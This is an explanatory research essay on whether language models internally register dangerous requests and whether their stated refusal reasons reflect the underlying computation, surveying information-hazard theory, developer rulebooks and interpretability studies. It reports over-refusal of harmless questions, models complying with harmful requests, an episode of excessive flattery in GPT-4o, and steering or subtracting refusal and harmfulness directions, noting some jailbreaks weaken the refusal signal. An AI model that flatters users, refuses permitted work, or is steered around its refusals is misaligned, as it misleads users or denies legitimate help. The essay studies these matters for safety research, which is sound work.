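# Do language models recognise dangerous information, and do they rationalise when they withhold or release it?

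## Information hazards and how language models are made to withhold

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to withhold some true information because it could help someone do harm. If a user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home, the model will usually decline briefly, give the reason that the gas could injure or kill people, and offer to explain which cleaning products to keep apart.

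The reason is sensible, and a chemist might give the same one, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the refusal. The model may have responded to the danger of the gas, or to little more than the word "poisonous", which is common in the requests it learned in training to decline. Or a separate filter may have stopped the model's answer and replaced it with a stock sentence. The user would see the same text in each case. Researchers can therefore ask whether language models represent which content is dangerous, and whether the reasons they give for withholding it (or for supplying it anyway) are the reasons that produced the answer. Both questions are about mechanism, and researchers can work on them without first settling whether a model has experiences or intentions.

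"Withholding" here means any answer that leaves out information the model can supply, whether or not the answer mentions the omission. "Refusal" covers only answers that openly decline to give it.

### What an information hazard is

The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011) defined it in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. For example, someone who believes a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it.

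Bostrom's requirement that the information be true has consequences for language models that he had no cause to discuss. Models make factual errors, so a model might give a recipe for an explosive with an invented step that could never work. That recipe is not an information hazard in his sense, although it might injure whoever tries it, and a developer would want the model to decline whether or not the recipe worked. The requirement also affects what counts as evidence of withholding. To show that a model withheld something rather than lacked it, an observer has to show that the model can state the truth under some other condition.

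Bostrom's definition covers information that enables someone to harm others and information that harms the person who learns it. His plainest example of the first kind is the enemy hazard, in which an adversary grows stronger by learning something, such as a burglar who learns where the money is and when the owner will be back. In the second kind of case, a vivid description of a fine wine may lead a recovering alcoholic to drink again. A believer who does whatever his scripture commands may drink sea water if he learns that the scripture commands it; the true information here is only that the scripture contains the command. In the Soviet Union in 1932, the people who found the body of Stalin's wife were in danger merely because they knew that she had not died of appendicitis, the official cause of death.

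Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information travels (as data, as an idea, through a role model and so on) and by type of effect (adversarial risks, damage to markets and norms, risks of error, and others), but not by victim. For a chat model, though, it matters a good deal who the victim is. When the worry is misuse, the person asking may be the danger and the people at risk are absent, whereas when the worry is harm to the learner, the person asking is the one to protect and a bare refusal may leave them worse off. OpenAI (2025) put both under the heading "harmful instructions" in the October 2025 edition of its rules for model behaviour, giving as examples self-harm instructions and advice that helps a user carry out a violent act.

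Bostrom catalogued information hazards but did not try to assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information. He also acknowledged that what counts as a hazard can depend on whose harm is considered. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that may be a good thing, but it is an information hazard for the criminal. Similarly, a government that regards part of its own history as a threat can call that history an information hazard.

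Developers have since adopted the phrase in their own rules. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced the first draft of a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to The Verge Today, one of the draft's rules was "Don't provide information hazards."

### What makes disclosure more or less dangerous

The danger of a piece of information depends first on how specific it is. Bostrom separates a data hazard, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from an idea hazard, such as the general idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb. That idea is in every encyclopaedia, but a reader would still need dimensions, materials and methods of assembly to build a working device. A model that explains the principle therefore gives a history student what she needs while giving a would-be builder almost no help. A much shorter and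 duller answer that supplied one missing dimension might complete the design for a builder who had solved everything else. OpenAI drew roughly this line in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an edition under which a model should not give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but no idea is in itself off limits for discussion.

The line between a dangerous idea and dangerous details is not always firm, because how much a detail adds depends on how prepared the person asking already is. Bostrom points out that the idea alone may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer, and that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one.

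Bostrom argues that repeating public information can still do harm. Someone looking for a way to do damage has a huge number of options to search through, and pointing to the few most potent ones shortens the search even if all of them are in print. He calls this an attention hazard. The argument seems to apply with some force to chat models, which are good at collecting and organising scattered material. Pushed too far, though, it leads models to refuse to repeat what any library holds, a failure known as over-refusal. This adds little safety and turns away the many people with ordinary reasons to ask. A fair measure of the hazard is the difference between what the asker could do with the answer and without it, though this is hard to estimate.

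The third consideration is who is asking, and why. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports an example from Anthropic, Claude's developer. If a user asks which household chemicals could combine into a dangerous gas, Claude should assume good intent and answer in the interest of safety. If a user asks for instructions for making a dangerous gas at home, Claude should be more hesitant. The two answers would overlap a good deal, because a list of mixtures to avoid also tells the reader which mixtures produce the gas. The requests differ in how much procedure the user wants and in the purpose that the wording implies. A model that answers the first and declines the second may therefore be responding to the hazard, to the apparent purpose, or to the phrasing alone, and an observer cannot tell which from the two responses.

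A model can judge a user's purpose only from text, and anyone can claim to be a toxicologist. Developers therefore address part of the problem by controlling access. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two tiers of access to its cybersecurity tools, introduced in August 2026 for "approved defenders". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of the company's notices, records that OpenAI released a life-sciences model to a limited set of customers in October 2026, and that each organisation needed approval and each user needed authorisation. Under such arrangements, the same question can properly receive different answers for different users, and a refusal may reflect the status of the account more than the content of the request.

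### How a chat model comes to refuse

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to continue text. It processes an enormous quantity of writing, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nothing in this stage teaches the model to decline, so it can continue a text about poisons as readily as one about gardening.

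Models learn to refuse in later stages of training. The developer first trains the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should respond, including how to turn down a harmful request. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers many requests, human raters or other models score the answers against written guidelines, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A refusal scores high if the request was for a bomb recipe and low if it was for a bread recipe. With enough examples, the model refuses requests that it never met in training, which raises the question of what it has generalised from the examples.

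This later training mostly changes which answers are likely and leaves much of the earlier knowledge in place, so a model can withhold information it has learned. A developer may also remove dangerous texts from the training data beforehand, but a model that never learned the information cannot withhold it.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company says it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules. One reason, which is relevant to refusals, is its belief that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. It thinks a model taught always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the person, might generalise towards protecting itself at the user's expense. It hopes that a model which has absorbed the reasons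 for a rule will act on them.

It is hard to tell from the scores used in training whether a model's stated reason for refusing is what led it to refuse, because training also shapes the stated reason. A rater who reads "I can't help with this because it could hurt people" can judge whether the sentence is polite, accurate about the world and suited to the request. But the rater does not see the computation that led to the refusal, and so cannot reward a reason for matching it. The stated reasons may still be true, but their plausibility is weak evidence of this, since this kind of scoring would produce plausible reasons whether or not they matched the computation.

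Researchers also look for evidence in the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The model may write several paragraphs about what the user seems to want and what could go wrong before replying, though many products hide this text or show only a summary. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own reasoning. But the reasoning is also text that the model generated, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

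The second is the model's activations. A model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which transforms it using the surrounding tokens as well. The lists at each layer are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. A fairly small open model might have 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers at each, or about 131,000 numbers per token. A researcher who can run the model on her own machines can record all of them. They are difficult to interpret, but they are part of the computation that produces the model's outputs, including any reasons it states.

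An external safeguard is a filter or other mechanism that the developer adds around the model. Often it is a second, smaller model that checks the user's request, the draft answer, or both, and then blocks the answer, alters it or sends the request to a different model. The filter may cut off the main model partway through a complete and accurate reply. A refusal that comes from a filter is therefore no evidence about what the main model represents, so anyone studying the model has to observe it without the filter or at least know when the filter has acted. This is simplest with open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run.

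### What the developers' rules ask of a model that declines

If a model's stated reasons can differ from the computation behind them, it matters whether its developers intend to allow it to withhold its reasons or to mislead when it declines a request.

Anthropic's answer is the more explicit of the two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, sets out rules for the company's general-access models, though some specialised models do not fully fit them. Claude need not share its reasons for declining all or part of a task if it judges this prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The constitution compares this to being a conscientious objector who objects openly. It also rules out giving a deliberately weaker answer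 while implying that this is the best Claude can do.

Bostrom's paper suggests why a developer might want that permission. He notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who sees that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he describes as a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A refusal that explained exactly which step of a procedure was dangerous would also create an attention hazard. Taken further, the same argument favours having the model falsely claim never to have heard of the procedure, which Anthropic forbids, because that would reveal less than openly declining to discuss it.

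Anthropic argues for accepting that cost because, as AI systems grow more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). When Claude gives a reason for refusing, it is making a statement about itself. Claude may decline to give a reason, but giving a false one would violate this standard.

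OpenAI announced its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the rules around five values, including harm minimisation and "honesty and transparency". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that definition, a model would violate the value if it denied knowing something it knows, or if it left out half an answer and presented the rest as complete. But the definition does not require a model to explain why it declines.

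In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to follow instructions except in categories that call for "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that keeps to what can safely be said. OpenAI also pledged to be open with the public about the rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, but this pledge does not require the model to justify each refusal. An August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October 2026 edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice.

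Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the new Spec that show more exactly where OpenAI separates leaving something out from making something up. In the first, a user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In the second, a user wants the model to get an airline's 150-dollar change fee waived by any means available, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family and has to admit that it failed. Neither case involves dangerous information, and in both the audience is a third party, so they apply to refusals only by analogy. The first is still instructive because "dietary restrictions" gives the colleagues a reason they can accept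 without revealing the pregnancy.

These documents describe what developers want, and both companies say that their models fall short of it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to report the discrepancies. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present a set of tests for how closely OpenAI's models follow it. Outside checks have also found gaps, including *SpecEval* (2025), which compared 16 models from six developers with published rules of this kind. It also cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec explicitly discouraged. The written rule had not changed, and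 OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

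## What counts as awareness of danger, and what model activations show

A model that refuses a request and cites the danger may not have registered any danger. To find out, researchers need a testable definition of "registered". There are at least four, and each requires researchers to show more than the one before.

In the weakest sense, which is behavioural, a model is aware of danger if it answers harmful and harmless requests differently. A ten-line program that declines every message containing the word "poison" would qualify, so this definition excludes few systems.

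Awareness is readable if a researcher can tell from the model's activations alone which kind of request it has just processed. This means the activations differ between kinds of request before the model starts its answer, but the difference might not affect what it writes.

Awareness is causal if changing that internal difference changes the output while the user's request stays the same. From here on, "awareness" alone means an internal state that tracks whether content is dangerous and affects what the model does.

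Finally, awareness is reportable if the model answers correctly when asked whether the request could cause harm. But the question itself may prompt the model to work this out, so a correct answer does not show that the model made the same assessment while answering the original request.

A model need not acquire these in order. A model that complied with every harmful request would fail the behavioural test, but its activations might still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

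### Why readable information may go unused

Researchers usually test for readable awareness with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They run the model on, say, 1,000 requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and record the activations. They then fit the probe to most of the activations and check its predictions on the rest.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a successful probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose half the requests are harmful. An observer who has not looked at the activations has one bit of uncertainty about each request, as with a coin toss. If the probe's average error on new requests is 0.2 bits, the activations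 must remove at least 0.8 bits of that uncertainty.

That finding is real, but it only shows what an outsider can extract. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any need for a cognitive system. A language model's activations carry a lot of information about the text it has processed. A probe could probably detect whether a request used British or American spelling, but that difference is unlikely to affect whether the model refuses.

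Harding therefore sets a stricter standard for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. She imagines BERT, an earlier language model, judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT normally marks words as nouns or verbs, BERT uses those marks to judge grammar, and the mark for "waltzes" was wrong.

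To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes editing the activations so that they carry less of that information, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model does its task worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so the edit has to work for every plausible decoder. Changing nothing else is also difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to make a request look less harmful might also make it look less violent in topic or less hostile in tone, and a change in the output could come from any of these.

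*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the requirement that a representation can be wrong, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about a system's successes and failures. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that compares inputs, in which a wrong internal value may help explain a wrong output. The requirement seems worth keeping for refusals because it distinguishes two faults. A model that refuses a harmless question may have represented the question as dangerous, or it may have represented it correctly and refused anyway.

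Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a higher standard for the related question of when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. They ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees. They discuss the truth of statements in general, but the requirements carry over fairly naturally to the statement "this request is dangerous". An internal assessment of danger should be right in clear cases (accuracy), stay the same when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning (coherence), be readable by the same method for poisons, fraud and hacking (uniformity), and help to determine what the model does (use).

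Herrmann and Levinstein's main evidence for such demanding requirements is the failure of earlier probes. Other researchers had trained these probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, with high accuracy, but the statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein think this problem is hard to avoid, because any dataset of settled facts will also be a dataset of, for instance, claims that are easy to verify online. A dataset of harmful requests has the same weakness, since the requests will have similar wording as well as being dangerous.

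They also point out that it is harder to check whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If a researcher flips a model's internal marking of a noun from plural to singular, the verb should change. A belief's effect on the output depends on other factors. A model that registers danger might refuse, add a warning, or answer in full, so no single output shows whether it used the assessment.

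### How researchers compute a direction

Most of the experiments on harmful requests use a particularly simple kind of probe, which depends on a direction. The researcher takes the activations for a group of harmful requests and averages them, does the same for a group of harmless requests, and subtracts:

direction = (mean of harmful activations) − (mean of harmless activations)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. The activations below are invented.

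| Request | Activation | Projection onto the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Harmful B | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Harmful C | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Harmless A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Harmless B | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Harmless C | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| New request | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

Subtracting the harmless mean, (2, 0), from the harmful mean, (5, 4), gives the direction (3, 4). Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. To project a request onto it, the researcher multiplies each number in the request's activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. For the new request, this is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0.

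The harmful mean projects to 6.2 and the harmless mean to 1.2. A probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 3.7, would classify the new request as harmful by a small margin.

Steering uses the same direction to test for causal awareness. The researcher adds the direction to the model's activations while it processes a request. Adding (3, 4) to Harmless A moves it from (1, 0) to (4, 4), the position of Harmful A. If the model then treats the harmless request as harmful, the direction has some effect on its behaviour.

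Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine near 0 is unremarkable unless there is a reason to expect a higher one.

The subtraction doesn't guarantee that the direction represents harmfulness. If every harmful request in the example had been a command and every harmless one a question, it would have produced a direction running from questions to commands, and the numbers would have looked just as good.

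### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely mediates whether it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this direction is different from the model's assessment of harm. Its experiments are the most direct evidence available on whether a model can register a request as dangerous and still comply, or register it as safe and still refuse.

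Zhao and colleagues studied three open-weight models: Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) and Qwen2 Instruct (7 billion). Before a chat model answers, the software wraps the user's text in a template, adding a few special markers to show that the user has finished and the assistant's reply comes next. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's own text (the instruction position) and at the last marker of the template (the template position). Activations at both positions can draw on the whole request. But the team had noticed that the models were much less inclined to refuse at the instruction position, which suggested that the decision to refuse formed only over the last few markers.

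In ordinary cases the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so any signal that tracks harm also tracks refusal. The informative cases are the mistakes. Zhao and colleagues computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then took the harmful requests that the model had accepted and the harmless ones that it had refused, and asked which average each was closer to. The score was a difference of two cosines:

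score = cosine(request, refused harmful mean) − cosine(request, accepted harmless mean)

A positive score means the request is classed with the harmful requests that were refused. The invented request at (4, 2) has a cosine of about 0.98 with the harmful mean and 0.89 with the harmless mean, so its score is about 0.08.

At the instruction position, accepted harmful requests fell mainly on the harmful side and refused harmless ones on the harmless side. At the template position, accepted harmful requests sat with the other accepted requests, and refused harmless ones with the other refusals. All three models showed this pattern, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in the later layers. The team also checked the tokens in between, and the instruction position was the only one where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harm in every model.

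The harmless requests that the model refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words. Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", a financial trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment with a company. Zhao and colleagues interpret these refusals as cases where the model represented the question as harmless but refused anyway.

The way the team assembled the data weakens that reading. The harmless average included accepted questions from XSTest as well as ordinary instructions from another dataset, so the refused XSTest questions may have landed near it partly because they were similar in style. The accepted harmful requests are more persuasive, since many came from a different collection from the ones that defined the harmful average. The team needed another source because the models refused nearly everything in the original collections. But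 the results are averages over many requests, and on Llama 2, the model for which the paper plots individual requests, the harmfulness score was positive for many but not all of the accepted harmful ones.

### Separating the two directions

The team next computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction position and a refusal direction at the template position, and steered the models with each. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 per cent of the time at the best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100 per cent of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal alone may sometimes not be enough to cause a refusal.

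The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2, which is low compared with the 0.57 between refused requests and the refusal direction. But the team read the two directions at different positions, so we would expect some difference whatever they encoded. Steering with either direction led to refusals, so the steering results so far were also consistent with two versions of a single signal.

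The reply inversion test was designed to distinguish them. The researchers added a question after the request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer that question instead of the request, replying "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. If steering makes the request seem more harmful to the model, it should switch to "Certainly", but if steering only makes the model more inclined to refuse, it should still reply "No".

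Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved Qwen2's answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, where the correct answer was "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The team reports similar results on Llama 3.

A model that still answers "No" on a harmless request provides only weak evidence, because it would have given that answer anyway. Cases where the answer changed are stronger evidence. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative words, even though the requests had not become harmful, as we would expect if that direction mostly controls whether the model says yes or no. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to a question about harm in the way we would expect if it represents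 harmfulness.

The comparison was not quite even. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to all the input because it had almost no effect when confined to the request. They also had to vary the wording of the question between models, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. I doubt that either choice alone produced the opposite effects, but a test that avoided both would be more convincing.

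### Harm across categories, and a filter built from it

If the harmfulness direction represents danger in general, it should be much the same for every kind of danger. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing a separate direction for each category in a dataset of harmful requests. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal direction was 0.89.

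Steering gave similar results. The team tried to make the model judge requests about hate, harassment and violence as harmless in the reply inversion test. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for that category worked every time, as did subtracting the one for adult content. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked only 32 per cent of the time, and subtracting the average of the directions for all categories worked 52 per cent of the time.

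Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a fine-grained understanding of risk. It could equally mean that each direction partly represents its topic. Either way, by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, these models have something more like several overlapping representations of danger than a single one.

The team also turned the harmfulness score into a filter, Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers and classifies a request as harmful if the result is positive. They built it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. The table gives the percentage of each model's own mistakes that each filter classified correctly.

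| Model | Refused harmless: Latent Guard | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful: Latent Guard | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

This method works impressively well as a filter for so little data. The harmful requests that the models accepted matter most as evidence about awareness, and on those the method does only slightly better than chance for the two newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, scoring more than 40 per cent as harmless. The simplest explanation is that the models complied with the requests scored as harmless because their activations did not mark those requests as harmful, at least in any way this method can detect.

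Latent Guard did worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught 34.0 and 31.7 per cent of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2 per cent for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7 per cent, but it correctly passed only 35.3 per cent of the safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5 per cent of harmful sexual content. After the team added a small number of examples from the same source, the figure rose to 94.1 per cent, so the activations evidently contained information that the original direction did not capture.

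Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They describe the paper as an existence proof that models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and warn that the findings may not hold for larger models.

### What else a probe might be reading

Most of the harmful requests that define these directions ask directly for something harmful, such as a fake news story or a guide to stealing a car, so a model could identify them by vocabulary or phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how far probes depend on such cues, using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters.

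When the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, the probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time. Most of the probes failed badly on new collections of harmful requests. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with harmful examples from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. It detected none of the harmful requests in another dataset, HarmBench, where random guessing would have detected half. One plausible explanation is that its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions, so it classified any instruction as harmless.

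The team then removed the harm from harmful requests but kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these correctly and labelled the rest malicious. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original datasets. High accuracy on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe has found anything beyond the wording.

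This does not refute Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues mostly read last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. The probes could also use any feature that separated the training data, so a probe that relies on phrasing does not prove that harmfulness is absent from the activations. The objection is weaker against steering, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that encoded only phrasing would change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

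It is not fully protected. Topic and tone are reasonable evidence of harm, so a direction that represented an alarming topic or a hostile tone might well change that answer. To rule out topic and tone, researchers would need to compute the direction from pairs of requests that match in topic, tone and phrasing and differ only in what someone could do with the response.

### Newer and larger models

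Zhao and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, and two later studies give evidence on whether the separation holds in other models. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are affiliated with Microsoft, found distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. They concentrated on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B but extended the work to versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters, so size alone does not seem to remove the distinction.

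They also found that the separation between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28, so at some depths the model's activations barely distinguish harm from refusal. The team computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, one of the collections of blunt requests that Zhao and colleagues had used, so the study is a replication across models more than across kinds of request.

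Chua and colleagues also read activations during the model's reply, averaging over its first 32 tokens. In some cases, the activations did not register harm until the model had begun to write the harmful answer. So a reading taken before the reply can miss awareness that develops later. They then trained the models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Afterwards, the models were considerably harder to misuse and refused fewer harmless requests. This fits the idea that the original models sometimes had a harm signal but did not act on it, although the training also included explicit examples of refusals, which would have helped on their own.

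*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what information a refusal depends on. The models studied included OLMo-3 7B, from the research institute Ai2, and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, both released in 2025. Reblitz-Richardson used stories and scenarios with moral content to find a moral subspace, a small set of directions that separates moral from neutral text. Ai2 publishes OLMo-3 at many stages of its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when this subspace appeared.

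OLMo-3's representation of right and wrong was nearly complete by the end of the first stage of training, before the model had learned to refuse anything. Later training rotated it by about 40 degrees but did not otherwise change it. The refusal direction had only a faint precursor in the earlier model (cosine 0.155). This suggests that the model acquired most of what it encodes about right and wrong from ordinary text, and that the refusal developers added later was largely new.

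The causal experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of its partner and measured how much the output changed. Copying larger parts of the moral subspace increasingly changed the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction had already produced. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

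So a harm signal affects refusal in OLMo-3, which is evidence of causal awareness in a 2025 model, but refusal appears to depend mostly on other things. These might include aspects of danger that the moral subspace leaves out, or features such as phrasing. The result comes from one author and one model. A less decisive comparison suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 draws on moral content more broadly, but the sample was too small to tell for Qwen2.5.

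Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also give reason for some caution about low cosines. At the template position, where the model is about to begin its reply, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, out of thousands, so unrelated directions can easily have a fairly high cosine. In OLMo-3, the directions for refusal and for moral judgement had a cosine of 0.10, while chance could produce values up to about 0.41. The measurement therefore shows no detectable link between them. Reblitz-Richardson calls this active separation, which seems too strong a claim for a value within the range of chance.

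All of these studies used models with at most 72 billion parameters whose activations outsiders can record. None tested the largest commercial systems, which may well represent danger in more detail. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions for different categories were more distinct in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2, but three small models are weak evidence of a trend.

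Reportable awareness is easier to establish. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether requests were safe. The models correctly classified between 96.5 and 99.8 per cent of the harmful requests and at least 99.8 per cent of the harmless ones, even though probes on the same models had failed badly. The test did not include harmless requests with alarming words, so these scores may overstate performance on difficult cases. They still show that a failed probe is poor evidence that a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

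The ability to report harm also appears fairly independent of refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson disabled refusal in OLMo-3, the model's score on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful when asked and still answer it, as some reasoning models do within a single reply.

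## Whether models track the hazard or only its outward signs

The experiments on activations start from requests that people have labelled harmful. A request may get that label because its words or topic sound harmful, because it breaks the developer's rules, or because answering it would make harm more likely. Only this added risk makes a true answer an information hazard.

The three properties usually occur together, as in a request for a working nerve agent recipe, so an experiment can easily treat them as one. The examples below separate them.

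| Request | Sounds harmful | Breaks typical rules | Answer adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill the lights in the hall? | Yes | No | No |
| Which nerve agent did the Tokyo subway attackers use in 1995? | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Translate this hateful leaflet into French | Yes | Often | It may spread hatred, but it teaches nobody a method |
| From this staff rota, when is the warehouse empty? | No | Probably not | Yes, if the user is a burglar |
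| How should I produce the protein in the attached file? (The file describes a toxin.) | No | Yes, once someone works out what the file contains | Possibly a great deal |

A model that reacted only to alarming words would refuse the first three requests and answer the last two. Researchers need many mixed requests like these to find out what a model tracks.

### Safe requests that sound dangerous

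XSTest was the first benchmark built for this purpose, and Zhao and colleagues used harmless questions from it in their experiments. XSTest contains 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe ones so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 machine-written prompts that seem toxic but are safe. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that the OR-Bench team tested 32 models and found a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal.

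That correlation would arise if models differed mainly in how readily they refused alarming language. It would also arise if every model roughly estimated the real danger and developers set the refusal threshold at different levels. In both cases, a stricter model would refuse more requests of every kind.

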